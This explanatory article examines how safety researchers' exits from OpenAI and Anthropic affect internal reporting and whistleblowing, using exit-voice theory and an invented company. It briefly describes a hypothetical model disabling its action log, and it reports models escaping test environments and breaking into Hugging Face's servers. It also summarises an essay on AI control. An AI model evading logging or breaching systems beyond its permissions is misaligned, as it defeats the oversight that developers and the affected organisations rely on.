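# Safety researchers' departures from AI companies and their effect on whistleblowing

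## Resignation, internal advocacy and whistleblowing: what the terms cover

Since early 2024, researchers have left OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most resigned, and a few lost their jobs. Many had worked on safety, and many issued public warnings as they left. Their departures raise the question of whether leaving changes how much they, or the colleagues who stay, later report about safety. A departure might remove someone who knew and cared enough to speak, but it might also free that person to speak and encourage colleagues to do the same.

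Outsiders have few ways besides staff disclosures to learn what AI companies would rather keep private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, says that most information about developers' practices comes from the developers, who release it by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty. It adds that employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the report cites, scored 14 major developers on how much they publish, and the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against them. Some of the unpublished information may come out through outside evaluators with access, and some only through staff.

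### One concern, several routes

Ana tests models at Larch, an invented company. In 6 of 200 trial runs, Larch's next model switched off the log that records its actions. Larch's written safety policy requires a second round of tests after a result like that, but the launch team has dropped the second round to keep the release date.

*Internal advocacy* means arguing inside the company for safer decisions, with or without a formal complaint. For example, a safety researcher might argue at a launch meeting for a two-week delay. An *internal report* is a concern raised through a company channel, such as a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board.

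Ana can also take the matter outside the company. An *external disclosure* gives non-public facts about the company to a regulator, legislator, outside evaluator, journalist or the public. Ana makes one if she sends the six logs to an outside testing group with her manager's consent. A *leak* is an external disclosure made without authorisation. Ana makes one if she sends the logs to a reporter without anyone's consent and asks the reporter to withhold her name. A *public warning* is a named person's public statement of opinion or alarm, and it need not contain any non-public facts. For example, Ana could post under her own name, without mentioning the logs, that AI companies are releasing systems they cannot control.

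A *protected disclosure* is a report that a law shields from retaliation because of its subject, its recipient and who makes it. Suppose a statute covers employees who tell a certain state agency about a serious danger to the public. If Ana sends the agency her logs, her employer, Larch, may not dismiss her for it. If she sends the same logs to a reporter, she might have no protection. Bommasani and colleagues write that existing protections tend to require a suitable topic and an established reporting route, which may lead to a company's own board as well as to a government body, so an internal report can also be a protected disclosure. They add that many protections centre on breaches of law, and that a company may break no law by releasing a model against its own safety policy. Ana may therefore have no protection if she can show only that Larch skipped a test it had promised itself to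 run.

Resignation is separate from internal advocacy and whistleblowing. A researcher could leave and say nothing, or stay for years and file a report every month.

People can disagree about whether a disclosure was authorised or a leak, as they did in a dispute at OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's response. He said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no further detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three made an unauthorised disclosure.

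### Warnings and disclosures

The press often uses "whistleblower" for people who have given a warning but disclosed no new facts. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The speaker of New York's city council, who had urged "AI whistleblowers" to testify, then invited Coxon to a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The web address of a video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* contains the words "anthropic whistleblower", apparently referring to Coxon.

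Calling a departing employee's public warning "whistleblowing" does little harm in everyday speech, but when counting cases, it means that departures increase whistleblowing by definition. If ten people leave a company in one year and each posts a warning, the count rises by ten, even if regulators have learned nothing new. A very narrow definition has the opposite effect, since a count of protected disclosures alone would miss a leak that exposed a real danger.

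Warnings can influence public opinion, and perhaps law, whether or not they reveal facts that only insiders hold. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and a US senator promised a bill the next day. Some statements fall between a warning and a disclosure. A departing employee who describes what colleagues privately believe gives outsiders some information, but no document or test result to support it.

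### Who counts as a safety researcher

Job titles vary, but a safety researcher is broadly someone whose main work is to find out how a model could cause harm, to make that harm less likely, or to advise on whether the model is ready for release. Some do technical work, such as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's "superalignment" team. The team was meant to find ways for humans to keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI had pledged the team a fifth of its existing computing resources. Others work on policy. At OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo was a governance researcher, and Miles Brundage led a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

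Such people matter for whistleblowing because they typically see test results before a release, reports of incidents, and the arguments over whether to release at all. Korbak's contact with METR concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive at OpenAI, opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation.

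A job title doesn't reliably show whether someone has this access, which can end well before the job does. OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026 and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". According to *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), he no longer had a say over new products before launch in that role. When he resigned five months later, he may have been a less informed potential witness than headlines using the word "safety" suggested.

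Some of the best-known leavers did not work on safety. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post, which describes three years of pretraining research at the two companies. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, and work on it makes models more capable. People in these jobs know what the company expects of its next model before safety testers have anything to test. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former staff of AI companies, reports that those expectations were what frightened Coxon. Capabilities researchers may know much less about failed safety tests or how an incident was handled, so Coxon could be an excellent source on the pace of development but a weak one on whether Anthropic follows its own safety policy.

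### The main exits, 2024 to 2026

Press accounts disagree on some of the dates. CNN reports that Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic announced his resignation on a Tuesday, but his post, which appears in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, is dated Monday 9 February 2026. CNN also calls Sharma head of the Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic pointed out that he was not its head of safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates Coxon's post to Monday, while AP dates it to Tuesday. Revkin shared it the same evening, Tuesday 8 September.

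For two exits, only the date of the news report is public. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) appeared on 2 October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported a day later that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned.

It is also unclear whether Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar chose to leave their jobs in the summer of 2026. Neither Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) nor Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026) settles the question. Business Insider covers Brundage's exit.

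| Date | Person | Company and role | Kind of exit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI, safety researcher | Resignation | Hetzner |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, superalignment researcher | Dismissal over an alleged leak, which he disputes | Hetzner |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Resignation | Goldman |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, chief scientist and co-head of superalignment | Resignation | Hetzner |
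| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of superalignment | Resignation | Hetzner |
| May to August 2024 | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI, AGI safety staff | Resignations | Goldman |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI, co-founder | Resignation | Goldman |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, head of AGI Readiness | Resignation | Business Insider |
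| January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, safety executive | Dismissal over alleged discrimination, which she denies | Tech Brew |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research team | Resignation | Entrepreneur |
| 11 February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist | Resignation | CNN |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems | Unclear | Forlini |
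| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI, chief futurist | Resignation | 吕 |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | OpenAI, former leader of safety teams | Unclear | Axios |
| By 10 August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | OpenAI, head of ethics | Unclear | Forlini |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher | Resignation | Revkin |
| By 2 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researchers | Dismissals | Tech Times UK |
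| By 3 October 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI, leader of transparency work on the safety team | Resignation | Constantin |

This is a selection, so others may have left in the gap between October 2024 and January 2026. It omits Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of xAI who left in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig. Tech Brew and CNN included them in the same wave of departures, but neither man cited safety as a reason for leaving.

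Not everyone in the table left over safety. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Achiam said there was no specific reason. One of Axios's sources saw the executive departures of summer 2026 as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders. Some of those who left also stayed in the industry. Leike and Schulman, for example, both joined Anthropic, another frontier company (Fortune, 2024).

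### Three hypotheses

The *thinning hypothesis* holds that departures reduce reporting by removing people who know about safety problems, care about them and would speak up. Kokotajlo told Goldman that of about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained in August 2024. If the hypothesis is right, the effect should appear first in internal advocacy and internal reports, but it would be hard to measure because outsiders see almost none of either.

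Under the *strengthening hypothesis*, departures increase reporting because they free those who leave to speak and prompt colleagues who stay to speak too. Brundage, for example, said he was leaving to have more independence and freedom to publish. Evidence for this hypothesis would be former employees disclosing facts they could not share before, or more reports and disclosures from their former colleagues.

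The same departure could lead to fewer internal reports and more external disclosures, a trade-off between "exit" and "voice" that the economist Albert Hirschman analysed in 1970. Counting both kinds of report together as "whistleblowing" would hide these opposite changes.

A third possibility is that exits and disclosures rise together because the same events cause both. The summer of 2026 shows how easily this could happen. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems. In July, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Coxon resigned in September, and two colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of the warning. Because many employees who stayed had already spoken out in July, Coxon's resignation cannot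 explain all of their willingness to speak, though it might seem to in an account that began in September.

Staff can learn of an incident long before the public does, so a departure that precedes the public news may still be a response to the incident. Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in. No report connects the two events, and the dates alone are not enough to tell whether they are connected.

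With dismissals, a disclosure may cause the departure rather than follow from it. Aschenbrenner lost his job over an alleged leak, and OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of mishandling sensitive information. If any of them did disclose something without permission, that disclosure led to the exit and is not evidence that exits produce disclosures.

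## How one exit can raise or lower the amount disclosed

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) sets out the best-known theory of how leaving affects complaint. People who notice that a firm, school or government is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or press for improvement, which he called *voice*. Voice includes internal advocacy, internal reports and external disclosures.

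### Why the people who care most may leave first

One of Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian railway of the 1960s, which kept running badly even though trucks competed with it for long-distance freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who suffered most from the poor service had switched to trucks and stopped complaining to the railway. The state covered the lost revenue, so the managers hardly felt the departures either. The same can happen in public schools when the parents who mind most about bad teaching pay for a private school. Officials may even welcome having fewer complaints.

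The argument holds only if the people most likely to leave are also the best at complaining. Hirschman thought they often are, because both traits come from caring about quality. Ana, the tester at the invented company Larch, is more troubled than her colleagues by the cancelled second round of tests. If a rival offers her the same salary, she has more reason than they do to accept. If she leaves, Larch keeps the people who were less troubled by the cancellation.

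Leaving is easy for the best-known AI researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, and days later news came that she was returning to OpenAI. If Hirschman is right, companies whose staff can move this easily should hear fewer complaints from inside. But moving to a rival helps only those who think the rival is better. That option was open to Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but not to Jacob Coxon, who thought both companies reckless.

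Easy exit can also encourage people to speak up, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a bargaining game. Members of an organisation lose something by leaving, and its leaders can keep them by changing policy. If the members stay, both sides avoid a loss, which leaves a gain to divide between them. Using voice also requires some sacrifice from members, but it gives them a say in policy and so a share of that gain. In this model, people who cannot leave have nothing to bargain with, so their voice has no power.

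Hirschman's own view was less stark. He thought voice works best when people can leave, but not too easily. *Loyalty*, meaning attachment to the organisation, helps by delaying exit. A loyal member stays longer during a decline and spends that time trying to reverse it. The member's threat to leave also carries more weight because everyone knows they would rather stay.

Some people are still affected by an organisation after they leave it. A parent who takes a child out of a bad public school, for example, still lives in a town full of its pupils. Hirschman saw that people in this position go on caring about the organisation. They may therefore stay too long, believing that things would be worse without them, and when they do leave they have a motive to fight the organisation from outside. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI endangers everyone is in the same position, because resigning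 doesn't reduce the researcher's own exposure to the danger.

Hirschman's main example of people staying too long was the officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War, hardly any of whom resigned in protest. He drew on an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how colleagues tamed a doubter by giving him a recognised role as the resident dissenter. The doubter could feel he had done his duty, and the others could feel they had heard the opposing case. Because everyone knew beforehand what he would say, his colleagues could largely ignore it. Hirschman concluded that officials who would never resign had given up much of their influence, however often they spoke up.

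A safety researcher could end up in the same role. If Ana objects at every launch meeting and Larch launches on schedule every time, her internal advocacy has no effect. If she left, Larch would hear fewer objections but lose little restraint.

### When leaving and speaking rise together

Hirschman wrote in 1970 as though exit and voice were mostly alternatives, so that more of one meant less of the other. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected in 1974 that people make two decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can also do both or neither. Employees who resigned publicly from AI companies did both. Staying and keeping quiet may be far more common, but the press rarely has anything to report when it happens.

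Psychologists later gave the quiet options their own categories. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) sorted employees' responses to a worsening job into four groups. Exit included looking for another job or thinking about quitting. Voice ranged from talking to a supervisor to whistleblowing. Loyalty meant waiting quietly and hopefully for things to improve, a more passive meaning than Hirschman's. Neglect meant letting conditions worsen through lateness, absence or lack of effort.

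They predicted that people with good alternatives to their job would be more likely both to leave and to speak up. A good alternative gives an employee some power, because losing the job would be bearable. Hirschman also thought that the option to leave gives complaints more force, but he expected it to make people less willing to complain.

Three studies tested the prediction. In one, 128 psychology students imagined a job where the supervisor had begun giving arbitrary instructions. Those with an attractive offer elsewhere rated their tendency to leave at 5.65 on a nine-point scale, against 2.44 for those with a poor offer. Their voice ratings were also higher, but only at 6.75 against 6.21. In another study, a survey of 473 unionised employees of a communications company, better alternatives again went with more exit and more voice. Job satisfaction, investment in the job and alternatives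 together explained about a third of the variation in exit but only 8% of the variation in voice, so speaking up depended mostly on other factors.

In the last study, 80 students worked in a mock newsroom where the task got harder and the supervisor's comments ruder. When students rated each response separately, better alternatives again increased exit and, slightly, voice. At the end, each student had to choose a single memo to send to the supervisor. Of the 40 students with a good alternative, 16 asked for a transfer, twice as many as in the other group. Eleven students with a good alternative and 12 without one chose the memo that proposed changes and offered to stay. So when students could make only one choice, better alternatives led to more exit but no more voice, which is closer to what Hirschman expected.

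*When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, by Rusbult and Lowery, found the same link between good alternatives and both exit and voice in a 1979 survey of US federal employees. Neither project studied whistleblowing separately. Rusbult and colleagues warned that people who take a problem to their supervisor will not necessarily use other kinds of voice, so these results are better evidence about internal advocacy than about leaks.

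Research on customers supports Hirschman more clearly. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, studied tweets to major US airlines and concluded that voice is more likely in concentrated markets, where an unhappy passenger has few other airlines to choose from. Employees may behave differently because an employer can dismiss them for complaining, while an airline can do little to a passenger who complains. Having another job offer makes dismissal less frightening. If this explanation is right, easy movement between AI companies could make worried staff quicker to leave and also bolder while they remain.

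Hirschman revised the theory after the collapse of East Germany. For most of the state's forty years, emigration to the West had removed people who might have opposed the regime. Hirschman (1993) described how emigration and protest grew together in 1989 and helped bring the regime down. Thousands of people were leaving at once and in public view, which showed those who wanted to stay how many others were discontented and how weak the state had become. Some demonstrators chanted that they were staying. Pfaff (2006) developed a fuller theory of the link between emigration and protest in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*. Departures can signal discontent to those who remain, but heavy emigration also breaks up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people organise.

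The East German case shows that one departure can remove a person who might have spoken out and also prompt others to speak, so the net effect on disclosure depends on the size of each change. The comparison with AI companies is limited, because East Germany was a police state with a guarded border, while AI company staff can resign without facing such a barrier.

### A count for one departure

Simple arithmetic makes the changes easier to compare. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements or estimates for a real company.

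Suppose that Larch has *n* employees who know about its safety problems and worry about them. Each has the same chance, *r*, of making an external disclosure in a given year, so the expected number, meaning the average over many such years, is *nr*. Then Ana leaves. As a former employee she has a chance *L* of disclosing something in the following year. Her *n* − 1 colleagues may also become more or less willing to disclose, and Δ*r* is the change in each colleague's yearly chance. After her exit the expected number is *L* + (*n* − 1)(*r* + Δ*r*). Subtracting *nr* gives the change in external disclosures:

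*L* − *r* + (*n* − 1)Δ*r*

Internal reports need a separate formula. If *q* is each employee's yearly chance of making one, Ana's own contribution falls to zero when she leaves, because she can no longer use Larch's internal channels. The change in internal reports is:

−*q* + (*n* − 1)Δ*q*

*L* counts only disclosures, so a public warning that contains no non-public facts adds nothing to it. Δ*r* and Δ*q* compare what her colleagues do after she leaves with what they would have done if she had stayed.

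Now let *n* be 50, *r* 2% and *L* 30%. Before Ana leaves, Larch can expect one external disclosure a year. Her departure adds 0.30 and removes 0.02, so if her 49 colleagues' chances of disclosing stay the same, the expected number rises by 0.28 to 1.28. To cancel that increase, each colleague's chance would have to fall from 2% to about 1.43%, a drop of 0.28 ÷ 49, or about 0.57 of a percentage point. If each colleague's chance instead rises to 4%, together they add 0.98 disclosures, more than three times the increase from Ana's departure.

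If *q* is 40% for internal reports, Larch could expect 20 a year with Ana and 19.6 without her. Her colleagues make up the difference if their chance of reporting rises from 40% to about 40.8%.

These changes among the colleagues who stay are small in percentage points, but the drop from 2% to 1.43% would remove two in every seven of the disclosures that Ana's colleagues would have made. The drop would also be very hard to see from outside. If the 49 colleagues each decide independently, about 37% of years would pass without any of them disclosing anything at the 2% rate, and about 49% at the 1.43% rate. Nobody could tell from a single quiet year which rate applied.

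The balance depends heavily on how many people stay. The table changes only *n*. Its two smallest groups match Daniel Kokotajlo's counts of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, although people outside a safety team may also be informed and worried.

| Informed and worried staff before the exit | Stayers' chance of external disclosure that cancels the leaver's gain (starting from 2%) | Stayers' chance of an internal report that replaces the leaver's (starting from 40%) |
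|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 1.03% | 41.4% |
| 50 | 1.43% | 40.8% |
| 200 | 1.86% | 40.2% |

With these values of *r* and *L*, the stayers in a group of 16 would have to stop disclosing almost entirely to cancel one leaver's external disclosures, and a group smaller than 15 could not cancel the gain even if its members never disclosed anything again. In a group of 200, a drop too small for anyone to notice would be enough.

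The result also depends on *L*, which could be far below 30%. A leaver might have signed a strict contract or want to work in the industry again. If *L* is lower than *r*, the exit reduces external disclosures even if the stayers do not react.

The person who leaves is also probably not an average member of the group. If Hirschman is right that the people who care most go first, Ana's chance of making an internal report might have been 90% when each colleague's was 40%. Her colleagues' chance would then have to rise to about 41.8% to make up for her absence. That is still a small change, but it may not happen. If they conclude from her departure that complaining is useless, their chance will fall instead.

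Internal and external reporting can also move in opposite directions. Suppose Ana's colleagues decide Larch's channels don't work, so their chance of reporting internally falls from 40% to 35% and their chance of disclosing externally rises from 2% to 3%. Larch then receives about 17 internal reports a year instead of 20, while expected external disclosures rise from 1 to about 1.8. Journalists would see more whistleblowing while Larch's board heard less about its own models. Alternatively, the resignation might frighten Larch's managers into taking complaints seriously. If each colleague's chance of reporting internally rises to 45% and their chance of disclosing externally falls to 1%, Larch receives about 22 internal reports, and expected external disclosures fall to about 0.8. An outside observer might mistake this for a chilling effect, although staff were raising more concerns than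 before.

In the formulas, the thinning hypothesis mainly concerns −*q*, the internal reports lost when the person leaves. The strengthening hypothesis relies on a high *L* and on remaining employees becoming more willing to speak. Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic employees backed Coxon's warning, which is at most a hint of such willingness.

### What the count leaves out

A former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Ana knows which tests Larch skipped before she left, but nothing about the model it trains next. If her chance of disclosing something useful starts at 30% and halves every year, it falls below a current employee's 2% in the fifth year. Throughout those years, Larch also lacks the internal reports she would have made, unless she would soon have left anyway or Larch replaces her.

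Who replaces Ana, if anyone, can change the amount disclosed more than anything the remaining staff do. If a new tester learns as much as Ana knew and worries as much, they restore the 0.4 internal reports that Larch lost, and Ana's outside disclosures all add to the total. But new staff need time to learn where the problems are, and Larch might prefer to hire someone less likely to raise concerns, or might leave the post empty.

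The count gives every disclosure equal weight, whether it is a set of test logs that proves Larch broke its own safety policy or a vague tip that a reporter cannot confirm. Internal reports vary as much in value, and a resident dissenter like those in Johnson's administration may make reports that change nothing.

The effect of an exit also depends on how many other people know the same thing. Suppose that five people at Larch know about a fault, and each has a 40% chance of reporting it internally, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 92%, and if one of the five leaves, it falls only to 87%. If Ana is the only person who knows, her leaving reduces the chance from 40% to zero. Losing one specialist with unique access can therefore reduce the chance of a report more than losing several people who all saw the same results.

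People also leave in groups, as in the wave of departures CNN described in February 2026. If five of Larch's 50 employees leave together and each has a 30% chance of disclosing something, they add 1.4 expected disclosures, more than would be lost if the remaining 45 never disclosed anything. But five people from one team may all disclose the same facts, in which case the later disclosures add little. To make up for the internal reports the five would have made, the remaining employees' chance of reporting internally would have to rise from 40% to about 44.4%, perhaps after they have lost the colleagues they used to discuss concerns with. Their reaction to five exits may also not be five times their reaction to one, because they might ignore one resignation as a personal matter but read five as a sign that something is wrong.

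## What a company loses when an internal safety advocate leaves

According to Daniel Kokotajlo, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, so the company is a good place to check whether departures reduce reporting. A lawsuit has also made public a complaint that one of those staff members took to the board before he left.

### The complaint to OpenAI's board

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board. He told the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, that Sam Altman, the chief executive, lied and set executives against one another. They asked him for evidence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he then wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to those three directors. The memo began by alleging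 "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

When Ilya Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors his memo about Sam Altman, he used a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. A junior tester would have had more reason to worry than Sutskever, who was chief scientist and had a board seat.

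The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. In May 2026, Toner testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Sutskever's approach had been a starting point for the decision. She said the directors had no single cause and acted on a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

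Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Hirschman thought that the threat of exit makes voice effective. The threat was effective here, but most of the staff used it to reverse the dismissal that the complaint had achieved.

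It is doubtful how much this complaint concerned safety. In one section of the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether their colleague Jason Kwon thought GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had heard this from Murati and did not check it with Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had been reviewed, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's inquiry, which found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Altman told the jury in 2026 that he was an honest businessperson and rejected the testimony to the contrary.

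### The exits of 2024 and the closed teams

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together ran OpenAI's superalignment team, announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. Sutskever did not criticize the company's approach to safety, but Leike did when he explained his reasons on X a few days later. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

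OpenAI closed the superalignment team that same week, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The company said this would integrate safety work more deeply into its research. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He left for Anthropic in August.

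OpenAI later closed two more teams. When Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, it broke up the AGI Readiness team he had led and moved its staff to other teams. It had recently set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which it closed in February 2026 in what it called a routine reorganisation. The superalignment team had closed after its leaders left, but Achiam resigned five months after his team closed, so his resignation cannot have caused the closure.

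The resignations and team closures are on the public record, but the size of the overall loss is less certain. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained. He had resigned in April, so he must have relied partly on what others told him. His estimate is plausible because press reports had by then named 13 people who had left, close to the 14 that his numbers imply, if he was counting the same people. Outsiders cannot check the starting figure of 30, which depends on whose work counts as AGI safety. OpenAI responded to Fortune's report of the estimate by defending its safety record, but did not publish its own count.

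Leike had also left OpenAI when he complained about computing power, but unnamed sources told Fortune that the superalignment team never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing resources that the company had promised.

### What leaves with the person

Most directly, the company loses someone who can see the evidence. When Ana leaves Larch, the six logs stay on the company's servers, but the people who can open them may not know the logs matter. A complaint can depend on very few people, as Sutskever's memo did. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. By the autumn of 2024 Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI, and D'Angelo was the only one of the memo's three recipients still on the board.

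Colleagues also lose someone to consult. A junior tester who finds a worrying result may ask Ana whether it is serious and whether anyone has raised it. If she thinks it is serious, the tester may report it or let her do so. Murati likewise passed material to Sutskever, whose name went on the memo. Brundage wrote when he resigned that some colleagues were sorry to lose someone willing to raise concerns, and that he hoped others would do so in his place.

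When a safety advocate leaves, the company can lose more internal reports from the colleagues they advised than from the advocate. Suppose that Ana and three junior testers at Larch each have a 40% chance of making an internal report in a year, and that the testers' chance falls to 20% once Ana leaves and can no longer advise them. Larch then loses 0.6 expected reports a year from the testers and 0.4 from Ana.

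Hirschman expected the most worried people to leave first. When they do, internal reporting falls even if the remaining employees are as likely to report as before. Suppose the 10 most worried of Larch's 50 informed employees each have a 90% chance of reporting in a given year, and the other 40 each have a 27.5% chance. The company can expect 20 internal reports a year. If five of the most worried leave, it can expect 15.5, so losing a tenth of the group removes more than a fifth of the reports. No public survey has compared OpenAI's staff before and after the 2024 departures to test whether something similar happened there.

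The company also loses a witness to its later conduct, though someone who has left can still describe earlier events. Sutskever gave his deposition almost a year and a half after leaving OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley testified more than two years after losing their board seats. But Sutskever could not tell the court from experience how OpenAI tested a model in 2025, as someone who had stayed might have.

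### The argument for staying

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris argues that even a few worried employees are worth having. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. He imagines a company that is in a hurry and does little more than talk about the risk of such systems, but has ten employees who take the risk seriously.

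The ten have little influence, so their measures must use few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work, or the company will drop them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing budget. They could gather concrete evidence of danger, put safeguards around the company's own use of its models, and research how to make those models trustworthy. They would keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris concludes that ten such people are much better than none, and that researchers elsewhere should develop methods they could use with few resources.

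Of these tasks, gathering evidence matters most for whistleblowing, because a regulator or reporter can do more with test results than with an employee's general unease. One reader commenting on the essay asked whether the ten might also leak or blow the whistle, and such evidence would help them do either.

Another participant, who had talked to many former employees of leading AI companies, said they usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. They made an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway.

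That exception raises a problem with moves like those of Leike and Schulman from OpenAI to Anthropic, which keep safety advocates in the industry but may concentrate them where they add least. If Ana is the only person at Larch who knows about a fault, her leaving cuts the chance of a report from 40% to zero. If she joins a rival where five equally willing people already know about a different fault, the chance of a report there rises only from about 92% to 95%. Who else knew what Leike and Schulman knew is not public, so it is unclear how closely their moves resembled this example.

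Defenders of staying also point out that outsiders cannot see most wrongdoing at a company, let alone object to it in writing at the time. Even if Larch ignores Ana's email about the cancelled tests, a court could later use it to show that her managers knew. Sutskever's memo partly supports this, since it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit two years later even though he had sent it by self-deleting email. A worried employee may also influence colleagues just by being around. People who build more capable models may take the dangers more seriously if they have lunch with a safety researcher.

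### Doubts about insiders

Several readers of Shlegeris's essay thought the ten would achieve much less than he suggested. One objected that almost no useful safety measure leaves other people's work unaffected, and put the group's likely share of computing power at about 0.3%. That reader still thought they could do useful research with that share, but doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. Another argued that if OpenAI did not give its own chief scientist's superalignment team the computing power it had promised, a rushed and less careful company would be unlikely to give 3% to people whose subject it didn't care about.

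The ten might also see very little. Readers suggested that a company could keep its teams from sharing information, or do its most sensitive work in a small trusted group. It might also decide that people worried about AI risk cause trouble, and so stop hiring them. One participant replied that information already flows badly, without anyone intending it, in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. In any of these cases, a worried employee could stay for years without learning anything worth reporting.

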